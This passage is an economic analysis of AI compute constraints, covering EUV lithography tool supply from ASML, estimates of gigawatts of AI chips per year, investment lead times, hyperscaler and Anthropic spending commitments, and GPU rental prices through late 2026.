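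Being early helped, and so did steadily growing demand, which TSMC prefers because it is cautious. The company is more eager to make Amazon's Graviton, an ordinary processor, than Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, even though both use the same process.

"Sold out" meant that Google couldn't add to its existing chip orders, which were already large. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

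In 2026 and 2027, the shortage is in finished wafers, which Patel attributes to a lack of cleanroom space. New factories should relieve the lack of space by about 2028. After that, he expects the limit to be the supply of chipmaking machines.

### How an EUV tool prints a layer

A factory builds a chip in layers, using lithography to print the pattern for each one. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The lithography tool projects the pattern of a mask, which works like a stencil, onto the coated wafer. Other machines use the pattern to add or remove material. A wafer made with a 3-nanometer process goes through these steps about 70 times. Older tools can print most of the layers, but about 20 have details so fine that they need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

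EUV light is difficult to produce. Inside the tool, a laser hits a falling droplet of tin three times. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A collector mirror gathers the light and sends it into the scanner (ASML slides, 2023). Glass absorbs EUV light, so the rest of the optics are mirrors too. The German company Zeiss makes them, and they shrink the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size.

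The tool can expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimeters at a time. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at around nine times the force of gravity. Then the wafer moves and the tool exposes the next rectangle. One pass covers the whole wafer this way and takes dozens of exposures. Every layer must also line up with the ones beneath it. According to van Gerven, ASML's NXE:3800E can place a layer to within 0.9 nanometers, the width of a few atoms.

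No company other than ASML has managed to put all this together. ASML had EUV light working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to make the tools fast and reliable enough for a factory. The tools could process little more than ten wafers an hour in 2014 and at least 170 in 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that holds the mask from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe. Patel says more than ten thousand suppliers contribute. He expects China to have its own working EUV tools by 2030, but not to be building them in large numbers.

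### From tools to gigawatts

To work out how many EUV tools a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs, Patel starts with its 3-nanometer wafers.

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

He puts the total at about 2 million passes once the other wafers are included. The remaining 0.9 million is about five passes for each of the 170,000 memory wafers. Memory adds so many passes because it takes so many wafers. A wafer of high-bandwidth memory holds only about a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect that to fall toward a quarter with the generation that Rubin uses. Ordinary memory would need fewer wafers, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One stack of the new memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, compared with roughly 0.1 for ordinary memory along the same stretch of the chip's edge.

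An EUV tool, by Patel's estimate, processes 75 wafers an hour and is running 90 percent of the time.

75 wafers × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 tools, which he rounds up to 3.5

Each year, 3.5 tools can print the chips for one gigawatt of critical IT power.

The world's chip factories had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to build about 70 more that year, 80 the next, and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030. If all of them were used for AI, which he did not expect, they could print enough chips for 200 GW a year.

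The tools cost little compared with the data centers they make possible. At $300 to $400 million each, the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Even if a data center had to pay the full price of its tools, and ASML doubled that price, the total would rise by less than 3 percent. The tools would then keep working for years. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* found that whole chip factories also cost so little compared with sales of AI hardware that Nvidia could afford to subsidize new ones.

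ASML has not taken advantage of this. An EUV tool cost $150 million at first and will cost about $400 million by 2028, but its speed and accuracy have more than doubled. Patel suggests somebody should offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools in two years, then sell that right to a desperate chipmaker. Speculators did this with gas turbines between 2023 and 2025. He doubts ASML would agree. Even if it did, a higher price alone wouldn't produce many more tools, because its suppliers can expand only slowly.

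### How far the ceiling moves

The whole calculation fits on one line:

gigawatts a year = tools × share working for AI × passes per tool ÷ passes per gigawatt

The terms are multiplied together, so a large error in any of them throws the answer off by the same factor. The table changes one or two terms at a time.

| Change to Patel's assumptions for 2030 | Ceiling, GW a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
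| Tools run 75% of the time, not 90% | 167 |
| 100 wafers an hour, not 75 | 267 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 400 |
| Half the tools work for AI | 100 |
| Half the tools work for AI, at 100 wafers an hour | 133 |
| Half the chip area per watt | 400 |

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is believable for older tools printing difficult layers, but it is probably too low for the world's tools in 2030, most of which will be newer. It is less than half the rated speeds Van Gerven gives, which are more than 220 for the NXE:3800E and 160 for its predecessor. But ASML rates its tools at a fixed dose of light, 30 millijoules per square centimeter, and a layer that needs more light takes longer. ASML's specification for an older model, the NXE:3400C, lists 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 but only 135 at 30. If the time per wafer keeps rising at that rate, the same machine would slow to 75 an hour at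 a dose of about 70. Patel says he left out future gains in speed to keep things simple. The NXE:3800E is almost 40 percent faster than its predecessor at the same dose, which would raise 75 wafers an hour to about 100.

His figure of 90 percent running time may be slightly too high. AnandTech reported an average of about 75 percent some years ago, or 85 percent for customers who put off upgrades. The tools have probably become more reliable since then.

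AI's share of the tools matters most and is the hardest to predict. AI already takes most of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. But Apple has most of the capacity on the newer 2-nanometer process in 2026, and phones, computers and other consumer devices still account for more than half of the demand for memory. If AI companies could outbid nearly all of these other buyers, AI would come close to the full 200 GW.

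Chip area per watt can be a misleading measure. AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimeter, and Patel thinks better cooling could raise this to two. A gigawatt would then need half as many chips, and the ceiling would double to 400 GW. But each chip might do only 20 percent more work. In that case, 400 GW of the hotter chips would deliver about as much computing as 240 GW of the present ones.

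Patel's wafer count may also be too high. At one watt per square millimeter, a gigawatt of chips has a billion square millimeters of silicon, the area of about 14,000 wafers. Patel's figure is 55,000. Defective chips, wasted space at the wafer's edge and the other 3-nanometer chips in the rack account for some of the difference, but the difference is large. If the real figure were half of his, a gigawatt would take about 1.45 million passes, and the ceiling would be around 275 GW.

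Most of these corrections raise the ceiling, but assuming a realistic share for AI lowers it. A range of 100 to 300 GW a year seems fair for 2030.

### When the tools would run short

A ceiling on chip production matters only if demand would reach it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that yearly additions in the United States will grow by about 41 percent a year, from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If the United States keeps its 72 percent share of AI computing, worldwide additions in 2030 would be about 117 GW.

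| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV tools in the world | 345 | 515 | 700 |
| Ceiling if all of them worked for AI | 99 GW | 147 GW | 200 GW |
| New US data centers (2028 assumes steady growth) | 21 GW | 42 GW | 84 GW |
| New data centers worldwide | 29 GW | 58 GW | 117 GW |
| Share of the tools that AI would need | 30% | 40% | 58% |

On Patel's assumptions about speed, the tools would run short in 2030 if AI could get only half of them, and as early as 2027 if it could get only a third. If the tools ran at 100 wafers an hour, half would be enough through 2030. If the forecast counts cooling and losses as well as servers, AI would need a smaller share of the tools in every year.

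This result is weaker than Patel's claim that ASML becomes the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029, but the comparison is not quite fair to him. SemiAnalysis bases its data center forecast partly on its own forecast of AI chips, so the 84 GW already reflects any chip shortage SemiAnalysis expects. That may be much less than companies would build if they could get all the chips they wanted.

AI companies want much more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. Elon Musk wants to put 100 GW a year into orbit. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. That adds up to 256 GW a year for four customers, which is more than Patel's ceiling for the whole world. Musk's plan would get around the shortage of power on the ground, but data centers in space need the same chips, so it would not ease a shortage of chipmaking tools.

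Not all of these plans will happen, but some near-term ones are large. SpaceX aims to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly more than 10, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists a later report about 2027 with "+50GW in a Single Year" in its title. Steady growth from the June forecast would give about 30 GW in the United States that year and 41 GW worldwide. Whether the title refers to the United States or the world, SemiAnalysis now seems to expect faster building.

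Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI computing will reach about 370 GW in 2031, with growth slowing to 25 percent a year by then, partly because of a shortage of EUV tools. That means adding roughly 74 GW in 2031, well under half of Patel's ceiling for 2030. A tool shortage could limit growth to that level only if less than half of the tools went to AI, or if other shortages also slowed the build-out.

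The forecast for tool supply has also changed since March. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools that year, slightly fewer than Patel had assumed, but it planned to make 30 percent more in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028. Output would then reach about 110 tools a year in 2028, roughly two years sooner than he expected. If output stayed at that level, there would be about 750 tools in 2030, enough to raise his ceiling from 200 GW to about 215 GW.

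Three months later, in October, ASML said that its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was studying how to add more than the second 30 percent, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. This is the best evidence so far that Patel was right about the shortage moving toward chipmaking tools, and it came earlier than he forecast. It doesn't prove that tools already limit AI, since ASML's customers also make chips for phones and cars, and companies that expect a shortage tend to order early and too much. Some of the tools they want for 2027 might also have to wait for a factory to put them in.

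## The view that investment and lead times set the pace

ASML can build more chipmaking tools and utilities can build more power plants if someone pays for them and waits. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that this wait would soon slow the growth of computing power, even though no single input had a fixed ceiling. Each expansion is larger than the last and takes longer to finish. Investors also want to see what one expansion earned before they pay for the next.

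### A year for every tenfold increase

Investors expand AI computing in steps because nobody knows how much a far larger stock of it would earn. In an economic model called GATE, the optimal choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI at once, a result that Epoch AI calls dubious. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to prefer steps of about tenfold and to decide after each one whether to continue. A company with $15 billion of computing that expands to $150 billion first, instead of going straight to $1.5 trillion, risks only a tenth as much if the returns are poor.

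Larger steps also call for slower kinds of project.

| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
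| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A cloud company can rent out hundreds of chips at a few days' notice. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Dylan Patel estimates that a new factory takes two to three years. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it allows about three years for construction and adds time for permits.

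Epoch AI's rule is that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Over the whole table, the lead time rises by four and a half years while investment grows ten-thousandfold, slightly more than a year per tenfold increase. It rises faster for the largest investments, by about a year and a half per tenfold increase between $3 billion and $300 billion. But the rule is loose, because the essay also mentions eight months per tenfold increase as if that were its main estimate, and calls four months plausible.

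### From $15 billion to a trillion

The essay's main example is OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025. Its spending on computing had grown 2.2-fold in a year. If its stock of computing kept growing at that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Suppose each 2.2-fold increase is one project and the first takes a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each project takes about four months longer than the one before.

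years for project n = 1 + 0.34 × (n − 1)

| Stock of computing | Date on trend | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

Growth falls from 2.2-fold a year to 1.8-fold during the second project and 1.4-fold by the fifth. OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars in 2033 if a tenfold increase adds only eight months to the lead time, and in early 2032 if it adds four.

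The calculation assumes that each project starts only when the last one is finished, and this assumption matters more than the exact lead times. A distillery that ages its whisky for twelve years can still sell more every year if it began filling more barrels each year twelve years ago. A company can likewise keep growing at the old rate if it orders its computing for 2030 in 2026. Long lead times slow it down only if the company or its financiers wait for results before ordering more.

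### Spending in 2026

So far, they have not waited. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its spending was growing threefold a year at a time when the essay's model projected that growth would fall below 2.2-fold.

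The hyperscalers sped up their spending too. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 and $740 billion by October. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that such spending had grown 70 percent a year since 2023, which implied $770 billion for 2026 with Oracle included. Oracle would have to spend only $30 to $50 billion to keep the group on that trend, though the companies define capital spending differently.

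Professional forecasters also expected slower growth. In 2025, the market research firm Dell'Oro Group predicted that global data center spending would reach $1 trillion a year by 2029. A year later, it moved the date up to 2026, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

Much of this money goes to Nvidia. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Its data center revenue rose 110 percent, whereas its AI sales had been growing about 70 percent a year since the 2023 boom. Higher prices may explain some of the increased spending, but the world's raw computing capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year.

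Spending has not slowed as the essay predicted. The year 2026 is an early test, because in the model most of the delay comes after the stock passes $100 billion. But growth should have begun to fall by now, and it has risen instead. Microsoft did cut its spending plans for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which is a small sign of the predicted effect.

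The hyperscalers could ignore the essay's cautious investors because they paid for most of the build-out from their own profits. But Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing 70 percent a year and their cash from operations only 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in, according to Fitzgerald. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) noted that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Lenders and new shareholders can ask for proof of returns, which the companies didn't have to provide when they spent their own cash.

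Even so, forecasters do not expect a sharp slowdown in 2027. TrendForce, another research firm, predicts that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend over $1.5 trillion, 60 percent more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Growth would be slower than the 106 percent TrendForce estimates for 2026, but faster than the 50 percent it had previously forecast.

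### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic depends on outside money more than the hyperscalers do, so its finances are a better test of how cautious investors and managers are. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange computing years before it knows what its revenue will be. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what he thinks possible, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

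This is the caution that Epoch AI described, and it may have been expensive. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. To meet demand, the company bought extra computing on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term deals, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on those contracts. But the loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence of whether AI computing pays for itself.

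Anthropic has since committed to spending much further ahead. Its November 2 filing to sell shares to the public listed $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. An amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due within a year, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045. The first year's payments are slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so the company is counting on more growth. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

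Lenders can rely on contracts like these instead of proof of returns. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, while spending only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the companies that own the sites can borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. They can start several projects at once without waiting to see what the first one earns. This could keep the growth in Epoch AI's example on trend.

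Some of these promises are firmer than others. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google can invest in steps by making $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic's growth disappoints, its lenders, landlords and cloud suppliers will all find out at about the same time, much as railroad investors did in the panics of the nineteenth century.

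### How much faster companies can build

Lead times can also get shorter. xAI finished Colossus, a data center with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges this case in its essay and puts the usual time for a project of that size at about two years.

Developers have a strong reason to hurry. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models a 100-megawatt American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. In the model, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. The study estimates that a typical American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, not counting the early work on land and permits. The first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, took 13 months.

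Gigawatt sites are taking less time to build than the essay's table might suggest. Epoch AI found that they take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, with xAI planning 12 months for Colossus 2. By July 2026, Colossus 2 had passed 1.2 GW of critical IT power, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus were running late. Epoch AI had expected both to reach 1 GW of total power by May, but in July they had 636 and 676 MW of IT power respectively, which is less than 1 GW of total power even with a generous allowance for cooling and losses.

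SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used satellite images to follow 138 projects and found that building times had fallen by five months. The average includes only projects that broke ground, so it leaves out developers still waiting for a grid connection or a loan.

Developers can also save time by applying for permits before they have the money to build. If a company already had every permit for a new chip factory, the lead time might fall from four or five years to the three years that construction takes. In Epoch AI's table, lead time would then rise by about nine months instead of eighteen for each tenfold increase in investment between $3 billion and $300 billion. But applications cost little compared with chips, and if many companies file them just in case, permit offices could develop the same kind of backlog as the grid operators.

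Colossus is only limited evidence against the essay, because xAI could buy chips from existing factories and so shortened only the data center part of the table. If everyone built data centers that fast, demand for chips would reach the factories' capacity sooner, and nobody has shown that a leading-edge chip factory can be built in close to 122 days.

### Why suppliers distrust large orders

The companies that make chips, memory and heavy equipment have reasons to be more careful about expanding than their customers are. A new factory has to run nearly full for years to pay for itself. A supplier that builds too much can spend years paying for idle machines, whereas building too little loses it some sales. Memory makers, for example, built few new factories after their last glut.

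Suppliers also know that customers who fear a shortage order more than they need. Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 units, and three customers need 50 each. It divides its output in proportion to orders, so each customer gets 33. If one of them orders 100 instead, it gets its full 50. But once the other two do the same, orders total 300, twice the real need, and each customer is back to 33. If the chipmaker believes the orders and triples its capacity, its customers will want only half of what it can make.

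Longer waits inflate orders even when buyers order only what they need. A cloud company that uses 100 servers a month and waits six months for delivery keeps 600 on order. If its needs rise by 10 percent and the wait stretches to nine months, it has to keep 990 on order, an increase of 65 percent.

| | Servers needed a month | Wait | Servers it wants on order | Orders placed that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
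| Before the shortage | 100 | 6 months | 600 | 100 |
| Shortage begins | 110 | 9 months | 990 | 500 |
| Shortage continues | 110 | 9 months | 990 | 110 |
| Shortage ends | 110 | 6 months | 660 | 0, for three months |

The company orders 110 servers to replace the month's deliveries and 390 more to cover the longer wait, so a 10 percent rise in demand increases its supplier's orders fivefold. When the wait shortens again, the company has 330 too many servers on order and buys nothing for three months. If the supplier reacts the same way, its own suppliers see even larger swings. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist becomes a wide swing at the end of a whip.

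Nvidia's recent orders could reflect either real growth or this kind of amplification. Its supply commitments rose 40 percent in one quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion, while its revenue rose 20 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The goods it sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. Assuming the commitments are all for parts and manufacturing, they would cover about a year and a half of production if Nvidia keeps growing by 20 percent a quarter, which is reasonable when its suppliers need that long to expand. If growth stops, they would cover more than three years, and Nvidia would have ordered far too much.

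Orders that a customer can't cancel are a more reliable sign of demand, because the customer would have to pay for anything it ordered beyond its needs. Nvidia won its place at TSMC partly with such orders. But even firm commitments overstate demand when added together. Google had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, and some of that probably pays for computing that Anthropic has committed to buy from Google for at least $121.3 billion.

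## What prices and idle equipment show

Orders for chips and turbines reflect what companies expect to need in a year or two. Rents and idle equipment are better evidence of current shortages, because owners rarely leave a scarce input unused or rent it out cheaply.

Prices and idle equipment should look different depending on whether power, chips or money is the bottleneck. If it is power, new chips sit in warehouses, developers pay extra for sites that already have electricity, and old chips lose value because a newer chip would do more with the same power. If it is chips, buildings with power stand partly empty and old chips gain value. If it is money, chips and buildings go unsold and get cheaper.

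### What a rental price includes

Most published prices are for renting a chip that is already running. They cover both the chip and its place in a powered building, which makes them harder to interpret than they look.

Suppose an old chip does one unit of computing an hour on 1 kilowatt, and a new one does four units on 2 kilowatts (these numbers are invented). The new chip costs $3.40 an hour to own, and space with power costs $0.30 an hour per kilowatt. With no shortages, the new chip rents for its total cost of $4.00 an hour, or $1.00 per unit of computing. The old chip does one unit an hour, so it rents for $1.00. If a shortage then doubles the price of computing, the old chip rents for $2.00 an hour and the new one for $8.00.

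If power is scarce, companies can still get new chips for $3.40 an hour. They will bid up to $4.60 an hour for the 2 kilowatts each new chip needs, or $2.30 per kilowatt. An old chip that earns $2.00 an hour is then using a kilowatt worth $2.30, so its owner is better off unplugging it. If chips are scarce instead, the kilowatt still costs $0.30 an hour, and the owner keeps the remaining $1.70 by running the old chip.

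| Invented case | Rent for the old chip, running | Price of its powered place | Left for the chip itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| Power is short | $2.00 | $2.30 | –$0.30 |
| Chips are short | $2.00 | $0.30 | $1.70 |
| Too few customers | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

A high rent on an old chip shows that computing is scarce, but the shortage could be of either chips or power. To tell which, it helps to know whether owners are unplugging old chips to make room for new ones, and how much they pay for powered sites. A shortage of money can move rents in either direction. Rents fall if customers stop spending, but they can rise if lenders stop lending, because fewer data centers get finished.

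### Three years of H100 rents

Each month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing about the price of a one-year H100 contract with a quarter of the rent paid in advance. It describes the survey in *The Great GPU Shortage* and gives the results, alongside a broader index of rental prices, in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column below shows the middle half of the reported prices.

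| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

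The two columns diverge in early 2026. The midpoint of the contract range rose 38 percent between October and March, while the index fell slightly. The index combines survey results with prices collected every hour from clouds and marketplaces, and gives the largest clouds the most weight. It probably missed the rise because providers seldom change their on-demand prices, which customers pay by the hour without a commitment. When demand grows, providers run out of chips instead, as they had by February. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the contract price the better guide. It also arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market well but has a stake in it.

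Even the one-year contract price differs from what most computing costs. CoreWeave has at least 98 percent of its capacity on contracts of more than three years, according to Patel, and can't raise those rents. The one-year price is a good measure of a shortage because it is what the next buyer has to pay, but a few desperate buyers can raise it a lot.

### A chip shortage in 2023 and relief in 2024

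In the first half of 2023, an H100 rented for about $3.05 an hour on a one-year contract. Patel estimates that owning and running one costs $1.40 an hour over five years, so owners were charging more than twice their costs. Server makers also raised their margins sharply during that shortage. Advanced packaging was limiting chip production at the same time, so there is strong evidence that chips were the bottleneck in 2023.

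The contract price for renting chips had fallen by a third by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis had called data centers the limit in March 2024, but a general shortage of data centers would have kept rents high for chips that were already running. SemiAnalysis may still have been right about the largest training runs, because a shortage of very large sites would have little effect on rents for smaller clusters. Large data centers are the best guess for the bottleneck in 2024, though prices provide little evidence for this.

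### Microsoft's spare chips in 2025

In a podcast interview in autumn 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was a lack of finished buildings with power, and that he could end up with chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. CSIS had said the same of the hyperscalers in general, but neither said how many chips were idle.

Developers were willing to pay more for faster power. CSIS cites xAI, which rented portable gas generators in Memphis at a far higher cost per unit of electricity than power from a large plant. Data center space was also scarce. The property firm CBRE put vacancy in the main North American markets at a record low of 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025, and tenants had already leased about three quarters of the space under construction. The low vacancy is evidence against a chip shortage, but it isn't conclusive, because a leased building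 counts as occupied even if the tenant has no chips to put in it.

Rental prices suggest that power was not seriously short. H100 contracts reached their lowest price in October 2025, at about the time Nadella was speaking. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, had come onto the rental market in September at a clear premium over the H200, an H100 with more memory. By November the premium had fallen to $0.28 an hour because so many B200s had arrived, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. A serious power shortage should have made the B200 much more expensive than the H200, since it does far more work per watt.

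Both accounts can be true if the shortage depended on the buyer. Microsoft needed whole campuses, while most customers in the short-term market wanted anything from a few chips to a few thousand, which smaller clouds already had running. Patel says suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion.

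Powered buildings were probably the bottleneck for the largest companies in 2025. The evidence is moderate, and there is little sign that the rest of the market was short of anything.

### Old chips sell out in 2026

Demand then rose faster than anyone could install chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. By March, buyers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

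Patel knew of AI companies paying up to $2.40 an hour for H100s on contracts of two to three years. The chips cost their owner $1.40 an hour, which leaves a margin of 42 percent on hardware about two years old. He says if companies could have bought as many new chips as they liked, H100 rents would have fallen from $2.00 an hour in 2024 to about $1.00 in 2026. Instead, customers were renewing old H100 contracts at the original price, in some cases through 2028. If power had been the main shortage, owners should have been eager to replace these chips with Blackwells.

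Better software also raised the value of old chips. Patel points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 can produce more output and each piece is worth more. He concludes that an H100 was worth more in March 2026 than three years earlier. That may be true for the companies using it, but the one-year rent was still about a fifth lower than in early 2023. Better models can raise rents for long only if the supply of new computing is limited. With enough new chips and places to put them, owners would compete and customers would get the benefit.

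Memory prices caused part of the squeeze, raising server costs so much that some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned clusters. Buildings were also late. Patel mentions delays at Nebius, a smaller cloud company, and at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google was also short of chips for its finished buildings, so the delays and the spare space were presumably at different sites, a mismatch that national prices can't show.

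The resale market for gas turbines, where speculators sell their places in the manufacturers' order books, suggests that electricity is not the bottleneck. In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported "surging turbine availability" in this market. They had already warned that turbine orders might be near a temporary peak, and said that developers had found it easier than many feared to get around the big manufacturers' limited capacity. If a shortage of turbines had been delaying data centers, few turbines should have been for sale. But owners may have been selling because their projects had failed for other reasons, and a site needs much more than a turbine to have power.

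Grid power was still scarce, and utilities increasingly asked developers for large deposits, letters of credit or a promise to pay for electricity whether they used it or not. Switch, a data center company, arranged a multi-billion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to cover such obligations. Even with these guarantees, a utility might promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later push the date back to 2029, usually without paying a penalty. The price of firm capacity in PJM's auctions had also risen more than tenfold since 2024/25.

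Chips remained hard to rent into the autumn. On September 23, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". The evidence that chips were the main bottleneck in the first nine months of 2026 is fairly strong, but power was probably the tighter limit for some companies and in regions such as Northern Virginia.

### Falling rents since October 2026

In October the worry was that data center construction would fall behind again. *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (The Week, 2026) collected reports of blocked permits, turbine shortages and local opposition. Goldman Sachs estimated that only half of planned data center capacity might be built in the near term, and the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant warned that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few working data centers.

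A month later there were signs of spare chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers said that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

Chips that were already running became cheaper to rent, whereas they should have become more expensive if late buildings had caused the surplus. An index of completed rentals from the firm Ornn showed Nvidia's B300 down 24 percent since mid-October, and the H200 down 16 percent and the B200 down about 9 percent since early November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell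 chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate, whereas a company short of power would more likely replace them with newer chips.

The fall in prices so far is modest. B200 rents were still 48 percent higher than in late August, and SpaceX's new price for small customers is roughly what its large ones already paid. SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut prices early, since either side can end most of its contracts on 90 days' notice and a large supply of newer chips is due in 2027. New American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asia may send more of those chips to the United States.

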